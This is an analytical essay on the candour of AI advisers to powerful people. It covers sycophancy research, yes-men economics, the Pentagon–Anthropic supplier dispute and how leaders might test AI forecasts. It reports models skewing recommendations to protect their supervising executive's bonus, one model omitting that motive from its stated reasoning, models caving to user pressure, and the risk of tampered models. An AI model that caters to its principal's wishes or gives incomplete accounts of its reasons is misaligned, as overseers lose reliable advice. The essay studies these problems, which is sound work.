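Kim sought advice and acted on much of it. He rejected the answer he got about whether he could escape the earnout, but accepted the one about how to try. ChatGPT seems to have answered the first question candidly and then helped with the second, which let him take the help and ignore the warning. Forethought's draft also allows a model to help after disagreeing, but not with harmful requests. A candid adviser would have repeated the warning when the plan was likely to breach the contract. The parts of the strategy quoted in the opinion contain no such warning, although the deleted messages might have contained one.

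His conduct was not necessarily foolish at the time. With $191.8 million at stake, an executive might knowingly accept a serious risk of losing in court. Park had told him that a simple dismissal would gain little, which he may have taken as a reason to try something more elaborate. High stakes made him work harder, as they did the students in Nairobi, and he spent most of that effort defending the conclusion he preferred.

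One case cannot show how often this happens. Lawsuits expose private conversations when a plan has gone wrong, but a chief executive who asks ChatGPT about breaking a contract, reads that it would be difficult and gives up leaves no court record. Such executives could greatly outnumber those who, like Kim, went ahead. The case does show that a capable executive with a large staff can proceed despite an accurate warning from a colleague and an unwelcome answer from an AI model. It also shows that the same AI model can provide both a warning about a plan and help in carrying it out.

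### Does competition remove leaders who ignore advice?

Leaders who reject good advice should lose elections, customers and wars more often than those who take it, so competition might gradually fill powerful positions with people who listen. If this worked well, today's leaders would already be good at using advice, and any who ignored a candid AI model would soon lose their positions to people who heeded it.

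The pension industry offers a test because clients can replace managers and returns are easy to measure. According to Goyal and colleagues, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny predicted in 1992 that the industry was too inefficient to survive in its existing form. The economists Hart and Perry replied that the waste might be a stable cost of doing business. Later evidence favors their view, since between 2002 and 2017 institutions were still choosing managers by past returns and personal connections that did not predict better results.

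Replacing the advisers did not help much either. Andonov and colleagues found that a fall from the 75th to the 25th percentile in five-year performance raised the probability that a pension fund would hire a new general consultant by 3.3 percentage points, from a base of 5.8 percent a year. Performance improved a little afterwards, but by no more than chance could explain. The funds were punishing consultants for bad outcomes, which don't always result from bad advice.

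Luck weakens competition among leaders too. Suppose a leader who heeds good advice makes the right call on 60 percent of major decisions, and one who ignores it does so on 50 percent. If each makes five such decisions, the one who heeds advice gets more right about 50 percent of the time, the two tie about 24 percent of the time, and the one who ignores it gets more right about 26 percent of the time. Voters or directors who kept whichever leader had the better record would often keep the one who ignores good advice. They would seldom make this mistake if they could compare hundreds of major decisions, but few leaders make that many before someone must judge them.

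Competition removes some bad listeners. The flattered chief executives in *Set Up for a Fall* were more likely to eventually lose their jobs, but only after their companies had spent longer in trouble. Their successors would have attracted flatterers too. Ambitious people may also learn the wrong lesson from the leaders who survive. Churchill became famous partly for rejecting his foreign secretary's advice to explore peace terms in 1940, and a leader who admires him can easily mistake an accurate warning for a similar test of nerve.

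Competition also has the least effect on the leaders who can do the most harm. A chief executive with a controlling shareholding or a president who has weakened the courts can ignore advice for years without losing office. A candid adviser would have to persuade such leaders without the help of pressure from rivals.

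## What changes when the client can choose, instruct and replace the adviser?

A retail client who dislikes an adviser's candor can ignore it or leave. A powerful person can also write the instructions an AI model works under, commission a custom version, switch supplier, or change the rules for how a whole government buys AI. They could use this power to get more candor or to eliminate it. Ordinary users have a little of the same power when a developer lets them turn off criticism. Economists have for decades studied a similar situation, in which bosses choose, instruct and replace human subordinates.

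### Why subordinates agree with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that employees can end up telling a boss what the boss already thinks, even if the boss wants the truth. Suppose a boss has only a rough idea of next year's sales and asks an employee for a forecast. The employee can produce a better forecast by working at it, but the boss cannot see how hard the employee works. If no better information will ever arrive, the boss can judge the forecast only against their own rough idea, and so pays more when the two figures are close.

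This works while the employee does not know the boss's figure. If the employee's research points to sales of 400, the employee's best guess of the boss's figure is also about 400, since both are estimating the same thing. An honest report is then the one most likely to match, and careful research improves the chance of a match. But if the employee hears that the boss expects about 200, the report that pays best moves toward 200. Write x for the true figure, b for the boss's estimate, s for the employee's research and h for what the employee has heard about b. If pay falls with the squared gap between the report and b, then

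report that pays best = E[b | s, h], while the boss wants E[x | s],

where E[b | s, h] means the average value of b to expect given s and h. The two are equal when the employee has heard nothing. When the employee knows b exactly, the report repeats it, and the boss has paid to hear their own opinion.

A larger reward for matching the manager's view makes the employee work harder but also slant reports more toward that view. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagreed, arguing that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

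Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on the theory, says that a boss in this position should hide their opinion until the last moment, but that real bosses with yes-men usually advertise theirs. It suggests they may be showing dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Even a chief executive has investors and customers to impress. A leader with such motives wants the visible agreement itself, so a better contract would not make the advice more candid.

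### Loyal advisers and competent ones

Dictators have a further reason to avoid competent advisers. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler whose chief adviser might join a plot. A competent adviser is better at judging which plots will succeed, and so is more likely to betray the ruler when betrayal is most dangerous, which makes a mediocre adviser safer to keep. Rulers with a weak hold on power therefore choose loyalty over competence.

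In Egorov and Sonin's later, dynamic version of the theory, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes, which makes the ruler care even more about loyalty. Bad decisions and repression then reinforce each other until nobody who knows better can stop a disaster such as Mao's Great Leap Forward. In this theory high stakes worsen the advice a ruler receives, while in Nairobi they did little to improve the students' judgment.

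### What carries over to an AI model

An AI model has no salary or promotion to protect, and a leader does not have to reward it for working hard, so the problem Prendergast described mostly disappears when a leader consults one. It can return during training, when people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. A rater who cannot check an answer can judge it by little except their own opinion, much like the boss with the rough sales figure. Cheng and Reshidi list raters' preference for agreement among the leading explanations of sycophancy. Users' approval can also make a model sycophantic, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

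A model can therefore be too ready to agree with a leader because of what it learned from other people. The theory predicts that this tendency will be strongest where answers are hard to check, as they are for most of a head of government's questions. Cheng and Reshidi cite a supporting finding that models accepted a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics.

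A minister can hide an opinion more easily from an AI model than from staff, who have heard the minister's speeches and watched his or her face in meetings. A model in a new conversation has only the prompt and whatever it picked up in training about public figures. Leaving the minister's name and preference out of the prompt therefore comes close to the condition under which Prendergast's employee reports honestly.

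An AI adviser is also easier to replace than an official. A dismissed official may talk to the press, and a successor needs months to learn the job. A leader who can try several AI models until one gives an approving answer can just as easily keep the most agreeable model permanently. Doing so would cost little, since developers have offered their models to US agencies for nominal sums. Conlon and Schwardmann found that competition for ordinary users does not seem to have increased flattery, but a single government can be a large enough customer for a developer to change a model for it.

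Developers also have something like a career to protect, because they compete for contracts. Cummins and Nyman (2013) studied employees who compete for a prize and found that the contest can turn them into yes-men, whose decisions agree too much with preconceived notions, and that individual contracts reduced the problem. If the same holds for AI suppliers, a government that pays several of them separately will hear more disagreement than one that has them compete for a single large contract.

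### A model that reports to the chief executive

A leader may get a biased adviser without asking for one. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether AI models skew their recommendations in favor of the person they report to. Each of eight models, from eight developers, advised a fictional company on an investment. According to one document, the chief executive, David Reyes, would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Another document described a spending decision for which the model had to give a dollar figure.

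The researchers varied three things. First, two sentences in the model's instructions made it accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm, and the request named the matching recipient. Second, projected income either cleared the bonus target by $40,000 or missed it by $30,000. Third, the model considered one of three proposals: cutting a $75,000 research program, deferring an $80,000 marketing campaign or delaying a $75,000 equipment purchase. Either of the first two would raise operating income enough to secure the bonus. The equipment purchase served as a placebo, because accountants spread its cost over later years, so delaying it would not affect the target. All the models had instructions to be objective and to consider long-term value. With 40 trials for each combination, the design called for 5,760 trials, of which 5,757 succeeded.

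So and Imas scored each recommendation from 0 percent (fund the item in full) to 100 percent (cut it entirely). When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts 8.1 percentage points larger, or about $6,000 on these budgets. Models that reported to the board increased their cuts by 3.5 points, and those that reported to the auditor by 4.3 points. The placebo had no detectable effect under any reporting line, so the models were not simply becoming cautious about spending when income looked low.

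Some response to a missed target may be reasonable no matter who is asking, so the evidence for loyalty is the difference in responses between reporting lines, and that evidence is weaker.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive against auditor | 3.8 | −1.1 to 8.6 | 0.065 | 0.129 |
| Chief executive against board and auditor combined | 4.2 | −0.1 to 8.3 | 0.027 | 0.055 |

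In these figures from So and Imas, p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the reporting line made no difference. The one-sided version counts only gaps in the predicted direction. Only the one-sided p for the combined comparison is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and So and Imas did not adjust for running many tests.

Follow-up experiments strengthen the case. In one, four models always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The threat to the bonus increased cuts by 12.2 points when it belonged to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it belonged to the other executive. The models also sometimes calculated the exact cut needed. Reducing the research budget from $75,000 to $45,000 frees the missing $30,000. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended exactly $45,000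 in 30 of 320 trials, and those reporting to the auditor did so in 13 of 320. Neither group recommended that figure when the bonus was safe.

Another result in the same follow-up suggests a more innocent explanation. Cuts rose about as much when the target was the company's published earnings guidance (13.6 points) as when it was the supervisor's bonus. The models may partly have been treating any target their employer cared about as important.

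Five of the eight models responded to the chief executive's bonus, by 9.5 to 18.8 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant response, and all three estimates were slightly below zero. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose a mix of models likely and unlikely to respond, so five out of eight doesn't estimate how common the problem is. When the main trials ran in April 2026, several of the models were no longer their developers' newest (the o4-mini tested dated from April 2025), and some were small, cheap versions. The results therefore show that a reporting line can bias a model, but not whether it biases the best current ones.

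A reader of the advice might not notice the bias. In one trial, the model wrote in its reasoning that ending the research program would secure the bonus, but that the bonus should not be the main reason. In its explanation to Reyes, it recommended ending the program because of the lead chemist's departure and short-term pressure on margins, and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that a short explanation leaves out many things, so the omission doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

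Telling the model to consider all stakeholders or to imagine an outside review had no clear effect, and the effect of asking it to identify conflicts of interest was uncertain. An instruction that named the $250,000 bonus as a conflict that must not influence the advice reduced the bonus's effect in four models from 9.7 points to 1.9. But whoever writes such an instruction has to know about the conflict and want the model to disregard it. The chief executive stands to lose the bonus by writing it, so the board or its auditor is better placed to do so.

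### Consulting AI instead of the board

A chief executive can also use AI to avoid consulting a human adviser who can dismiss them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this choice, in which the board both advises the chief executive and decides whether to replace them. Asking the board for advice is risky because it reveals that the chief executive could not solve the problem alone.

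In the model, each deal has a difficulty and each chief executive a level of knowledge, both equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A chief executive can assess a deal alone if their knowledge at least matches its difficulty. Their expected knowledge is 0.5 at the start, but falls to about 0.33 once the board learns that the chief executive could not assess a deal, which makes a replacement look more attractive. Shareholders who want the chief executive to ask for help must therefore choose a somewhat friendly board, one that will sometimes keep a chief executive when a better one is available.

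AI gives the chief executive an alternative to asking the board for help. Suppose an AI model can solve 60 percent of the deals that defeat the chief executive. The board could solve them all, but the time this takes would reduce the value of each solved deal by 10 percent. The company does better if the chief executive asks the board. The chief executive may still prefer the AI model because it is private, nearly free, and does not make the board think less of them. This temptation grows as the AI model becomes more capable.

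Ferreira and Li conclude that shareholders would respond by making the board less independent, so that chief executives can ask it for advice more safely. Chief executives would then keep their jobs more often and earn less. In their model, the lower pay exactly offsets the greater security, so AI that can solve problems on its own makes the company worse off without benefiting the chief executive. AI that improves the chief executive's skills also leads to a less independent board, but it raises the company's value. Giving the board AI as well reduces these effects, and reverses them only if AI helps directors much more than it helps the chief executive.

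The conclusion depends on Ferreira and Li's assumption that the company cannot stop the chief executive from using AI or see when they do. If directors could read the conversations, asking AI would reveal the chief executive's ignorance to them just as asking them directly would, and shareholders would have less reason to weaken the board. A rule giving directors access would be hard to enforce against someone who uses a personal account or, like Krafton's Changhan Kim, deletes the chat.

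The theory also leaves out flattery, since its AI model either solves a problem or fails. An AI model that encouraged bad deals would make bypassing the board more harmful. Private AI may thus lead chief executives to seek advice more often while weakening the board, the one adviser that can insist they follow it. To prevent this, a board could ask to see the advice the chief executive received from AI before approving a large deal. That would still be more acceptable than the theory's recommendation of a friendlier board, because directors would remain free to dismiss a chief executive who ignores good advice.

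### Rules about neutrality

Governments can influence an AI adviser's views by setting conditions for buying it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires models to be accurate and objective, and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology.

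The first principle is close to a legal demand for candor, but its effect depends on who decides whether a model has met it. An agency might call a model biased for giving an unwelcome answer about one of the government's own policies, so a supplier that fears losing the contract has a reason to avoid such answers. This is the problem Prendergast describes, except that the boss's opinion is already public. Relying on officials' impressions to judge models would make the problem more likely. Agencies could limit it by testing models on questions with established answers and by checking whether a model treats matching claims from left and right alike.

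### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI, rather than candid advice, shows how much pressure a government can put on a supplier. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

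The government's response went well beyond ending a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the President and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

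The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its systems. An internal memorandum cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which the department took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company," according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

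Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had not given it the legally required notice and chance to respond.

The company sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results.

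| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Northern District of California | Blocked the government's measures for the time being as likely unlawful |
| April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the separate designation under a 2018 procurement law |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Set aside the designation under the narrower law |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by 2–1 |

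The California court called the government's record "slim". The D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute the California ruling under the narrower law, but it read the 2018 law as covering any supplier able to manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the majority observed that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The majority rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

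Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

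### An obedient tool or an untrusted supplier

One reading of the dispute is that the state wants a tool that does as it is told, and the breadth of the measures supports this. A department worried only about its own systems could have stopped buying Claude for them, without trying to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, notes that the department used a rarely invoked statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. If this reading is right, a government that punishes a supplier for limiting what its model will do might also punish one whose model gives unwelcome advice.

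The other reading is that the state reasonably distrusts a product that a private company can change. Nobody can inspect a large AI model and see exactly what it will do. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. The concern is stronger for advice than for weapons, because a weapon's failure to fire is obvious, while a prime minister might never notice that an update had made an adviser slightly more favorable to its developer's interests. Such a model would resemble the vizier in Egorov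 and Sonin's theory, whose competence makes a change of loyalty more dangerous.

The two readings of the Pentagon's motives predict different behavior. A buyer who fears that a supplier will alter the model should want advance notice of updates, independent tests of each new version, or a copy that the supplier cannot change. It should want these from every supplier, since one that accepts "any lawful use" can alter its next model just as easily. A buyer who wants obedience would be satisfied by the "any lawful use" term. The Pentagon made that term its central demand, which fits a desire for obedience better. But the term also gives some protection against alteration, because a supplier that signed it would be in breach if it later withheld a lawful function. Both motives were probably present, and the courts did not have to separate them.

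They are hard to separate in practice too, because the best protection against the supplier also removes a protection against the leader. A government that runs its own copy of a model and controls every update no longer has to trust the developer. But the leader's office can then instruct or retrain the model to stop objecting, and no outside company can refuse. Giving control of the copy to an independent body, such as a national audit office, would protect the advice from both the developer and the leader, but only if the leader agreed to the arrangement and did not interfere with it afterwards.

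## Can a principal tell whether the advice was good?

A government leader who receives advice from an AI and the audit office in charge of that AI would both need some way to judge the advice. A principal who cannot tell good advice from bad has little reason to put up with an adviser who is candid but annoying. Judging advice by how things turn out works poorly even in finance, where outcomes are unusually easy to measure.

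### Thirty-six years to detect skill

Suppose a fund manager is skilled enough to beat the market by 2 percent a year on average. In any one year luck pushes the result well above or below that figure. Investors call the typical size of these swings the tracking error, and here it is 6 percent. Over T years the swings partly cancel out, which leaves the average uncertain by about 6/√T percent, its standard error. Researchers usually want an average to be about two standard errors above zero before they treat it as evidence of skill. If t is the number of standard errors, then

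t = excess return / (tracking error / √T), and so T = (t × tracking error / excess return)².

With t = 2, T is (2 × 6 / 2)², or 36 years. For a manager who beats the market by 1 percent a year, T is 144 years. Even after 36 years, the manager in the example has only about an even chance of passing the test, because bad luck is as likely as good.

Clients in finance do have other evidence. Markets price their investments every day, and an index fund shows roughly what they would have earned without the manager. Fees are certain to reduce returns, so when the seller discloses a high fee, a client can act on it without waiting decades. Researchers can also pool data on thousands of similar clients, which is how Linnainmaa and colleagues showed that Canadian advisers' clients were losing money.

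A head of government or a company board has little way to tell whether advice was good, because a war, a merger or a major law happens once and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A board that buys a rival company sees the combined profits but not what the two companies would have earned separately. Even if the purchase succeeds, an adviser who called it a reckless gamble may have been right.

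Experts disagree too, so asking them to judge the advice does not solve the problem. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent geopolitical analysts often disagreed about how the cold war was going. Some of them must have been wrong, even though any of them could have advised a president.

### A hundred questions

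A leader can test an AI model far more thoroughly than a human adviser, because the same model can answer any number of questions. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and a coin toss would get half of them right. On n questions, luck moves an adviser's score by about 0.5/√n. To tell an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time from a coin, at two standard errors, the leader needs

0.1 = 2 × 0.5/√n, and so n = 100.

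A prime minister who makes two comparable decisions a year would need 50 years to test a human adviser this way. A model can answer 100 questions in minutes, although someone may have to wait for events to settle the answers. The wait can be only a few months. In one tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus scored 173 AI forecasting bots on 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026.

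Choosing between two good advisers takes more questions. If one is right 60 percent of the time and the other 55 percent, a principal would need to ask each of them nearly 800 questions to tell which is better, or somewhat fewer if both find the same questions hard. No human adviser will ever have a record that long on decisions of state.

### How well AI models forecast

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Alexander notes that hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

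*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that by July 2026 several AI systems' scores on this continuing test were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, many of which concern one-off events. The comparison is indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them.

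Metaculus compares forecasts by people and bots on the same current questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, a gap that luck could easily explain. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a leader's office would do better to pick models with good records than to average as many as it can find.

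Some of the models' forecasting success may come from copying market prices. Questions taken from prediction markets have a price, which is itself a forecast by people with money at stake. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports that forecasts by an OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, but the problem is real for leaders, because there is no market price to copy when the question is whether a secret negotiating offer will work.

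Testing many models also makes it more likely that some will do well by luck. If 527 forecasters had no skill beyond the market's, about 12 would finish two standard errors above it by chance. ForecastBench had tested 527 by August 2026, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none beat the market price it had been given after correcting for the number of tests. An office that tests hundreds of models and picks the winner risks repeating the mistake of the pension funds that hired whichever manager had just done well. Unlike a pension fund, the office can test its choice on a few hundred new questions before relying on it.

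### Why a good record may not carry over

A model can do well on questions about the past because it has already read the answers, either in its training data or in a search result. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses a system that appeared to match superforecasters in two rounds of old questions. Later information had leaked into an estimated 1.65 percent of its search results. The system's developers also tested it on 64 markets that had not yet resolved, but acknowledged that these were too few to distinguish its performance from that of the market consensus. Using questions about the future avoids the leak, but the tester has to wait for the outcomes.

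The record also covers only one version of a model. The Metaculus results show how quickly performance can improve, but an update can also make a model worse, as one did with GPT-4o. A government could keep a private set of questions and rerun the test after each update. It would have to keep adding new questions, since the answers to old ones eventually end up in the training data.

The hardest problem is that test questions may not resemble the decision a leader faces. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* observes that the benchmark's questions resolved so far lean toward short horizons and routine data series, while the company's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, even found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and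 might suddenly change course. Epidemics and financial markets often behave like this, so a model chosen for its general ranking could do badly in the emergencies where a leader most wants help.

According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months.

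Leaders also need conditional forecasts, because they mostly want to know what will happen if they act and what will happen if they do not. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions, about a year before he wrote, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

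Even a sound conditional forecast can mislead. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about the consequences of strict AI safety legislation in the United States. The model gave such a law a 1.5 percent chance of passing and reasoned that only a severe shock could bring it about. It forecast a 62 percent chance of damages if the law passed, because the same shock would probably cause them. FutureSearch considers this good reasoning in answer to the wrong question. A politician could read the 62 percent as a warning against the law, though it is almost no evidence of what the law would do.

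A minister who asks whether a war will spread if the government sends troops faces the same problem. Governments tend to send troops when a war is already getting worse, so a model could correctly associate troops with escalation even if sending them would prevent it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying the difference between association and causation with Freeciv, a strategy game. They can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, which lets them compare a model's causal forecasts with what happens in each version. It is unclear how well success in a game predicts success in foreign policy.

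### Changing the client

A principal who doesn't know the right answer can still test for catering by asking the model the same question several times and changing only the information it has about the client. The true effect of a tax cut on growth does not depend on whether the minister likes the tax cut, so a model whose forecast changes with the minister's opinion is catering.

Varying wishes and beliefs separately, as Egorov and Sonin suggest, can also reveal how far an AI responds to the facts. A simple invented formula explains why:

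advice = w × evidence + (1 − w) × client's belief + c × client's wish.

Here w is the weight the model puts on its own evidence, c is the amount of catering, and the wish is +1 if the minister wants the tax cut and −1 if the minister opposes it. Suppose the prompt describes a minister who wants the cut, and the staff change only the growth rate the minister expects. The model forecasts 2.4 percent growth when the minister expects 1 percent, and 3.2 percent when the minister expects 3 percent. The forecast rises by 0.8 points when the minister's expectation rises by 2, so 1 − w is 0.8/2 = 0.4, and w is 0.6.

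The staff then keep the belief at 3 percent and describe a minister who opposes the cut. The forecast drops from 3.2 to 2.6 percent. The wish changed by 2 units and the advice by 0.6 percentage points, so c is 0.3. If the formula is right, the staff can also work out that the evidence behind the answers points to growth of about 2.8 percent.

An AI may be right to give some weight to a minister's belief, because the minister might have information it lacks. But a minister's wish is not evidence about growth, so an honest forecast should give it no weight, which means a c of zero. Measuring c also helps a leader interpret later advice, since in Conlon and Schwardmann's model only people who underestimate an AI's sycophancy mistake its excess agreement for evidence.

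Mullainathan and colleagues sent auditors with different portfolios to financial advisers, which took hundreds of visits. To test an AI model in a similar way, a clerk could run 20 copies of each prompt in an hour and average out the random variation in the answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar method to politics, varying the user's identity and the user's opinions on subjects such as welfare.

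A model might recognize the test and behave better than usual, especially if the prompts differ from how the leader normally writes. The test also detects only catering, so the Canadian advisers who put their own savings in expensive funds would have passed, since they apparently believed what they told everyone.

### An adviser who may be lying

Catering is fairly predictable, but a leader may also worry that a supplier or a foreign government has tampered with the model. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how to use an adviser who is truthful only with a known probability, α. The rest of the time the adviser could say anything. They assume a cautious decision-maker who chooses the rule with the highest value of

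α × payoff from truthful advice + (1 − α) × worst possible payoff from untruthful advice.

The best rule is to believe moderate advice and discount extreme advice. The decision-maker takes a report at face value if it falls within what Dworczak and Smolin call the trust region, and treats any report outside it as if it were the nearest report on the boundary. This limits the damage from a lie by capping how far any one report can move the decision.

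Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a neighboring country will invade, and can scale the defenses to the risk. The adviser always knows the truth and is honest 80 percent of the time. When the adviser says that invasion is certain, the leader should act as if the chance were 80 percent, because in the worst case the other 20 percent of such reports are lies. If the adviser is honest only 60 percent of the time, the leader should act as if the chance were 60 percent, and if the adviser is honest half the time, the report is worthless.

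If the choice is yes or no, such as whether to sign a treaty, and the leader has no private information, the best rule is generally to trust the adviser completely or not at all. An adviser who is truthful less than half the time is never worth listening to. That threshold can be much lower when there are many possibilities. Suppose ten officials are equally likely to have leaked a document. A guess would be right 10 percent of the time, while following an adviser who is truthful 20 percent of the time would be right at least 20 percent of the time.

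The leader still has to estimate α. A long record of correct forecasts helps, but a compromised model could give correct answers on every test and a false one on the decision that matters. The rule also discounts extreme advice the most, so it weakens a truthful adviser's warning of disaster. That drawback is worth accepting for protection against sabotage, but a leader who only suspects flattery should not accept it, because flatterers seldom invent disasters.

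### Are models more candid where answers can be checked?

If someone can catch a model agreeing with a mistake, its developer can train it to stop. Models should therefore be more candid on questions with clear answers. The evidence partly supports this.

The most encouraging result comes from *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026), which analyzed 3,360 conversations with seven AI models. A simulated investor asked each model about one of 12 investments, ranging from an ordinary index fund to frauds such as schemes with mathematically impossible returns. In half of the conversations the investor asked neutrally, and in the other half the investor was already enthusiastic. The investor then pushed back, for example by claiming to have done research or citing other people who had invested.

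Investors' enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings. On a scale from 0 to 5, warnings about frauds averaged 4.57 for neutral investors and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones. None of the models endorsed a fraud in its first answer. Powdthavee gave the same advisory role to 1,201 people, who endorsed the frauds 13 to 14 percent of the time. After the investor pushed back, 16 to 26 percent of people said they had dropped their warning, depending on the type of fraud and how the investor had first asked. The AI models dropped theirs in 0 to 8 percent of answers.

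The people were not professional advisers, although most scored well on financial literacy. The models endorsed the sound, low-risk investments only 44 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for people, so part of the models' advantage on frauds may come from endorsing investments less often in general. But they hardly ever warned against the sound investments, which shows that they could distinguish them from frauds.

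GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, began with strong warnings but weakened them by an average of 2.3 points when the investor pushed back. The versions of Claude and Gemini in the study became slightly firmer. If models were candid only because the answer was clear, pressure should have weakened their warnings more where the signs of fraud were subtler. Powdthavee predicted this effect but did not find it, although the models' first warnings were weaker in the subtlest cases.

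Powdthavee contrasts these results with the flattery that Cheng and colleagues found in personal disputes, and suggests that the arithmetic of fraud is harder to dispute than a social judgment. Developers also train models to avoid helping with harm, which could override their tendency to agree. This second explanation would reassure a leader less, because a foolish but legal policy might not trigger the training that makes a model firm about a Ponzi scheme.

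*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a clear answer is not enough. Researchers at Writer, an AI company, asked eight models questions about companies' finances, with reference answers that anyone could check against company filings. In some trials the user told the model it was wrong, and in others the user also proposed a different answer. In a third version, the model received invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behavior, written to favor a wrong answer.

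| Model | No pressure | User says the answer is wrong | User proposes another answer | Model knows preferences that favor a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

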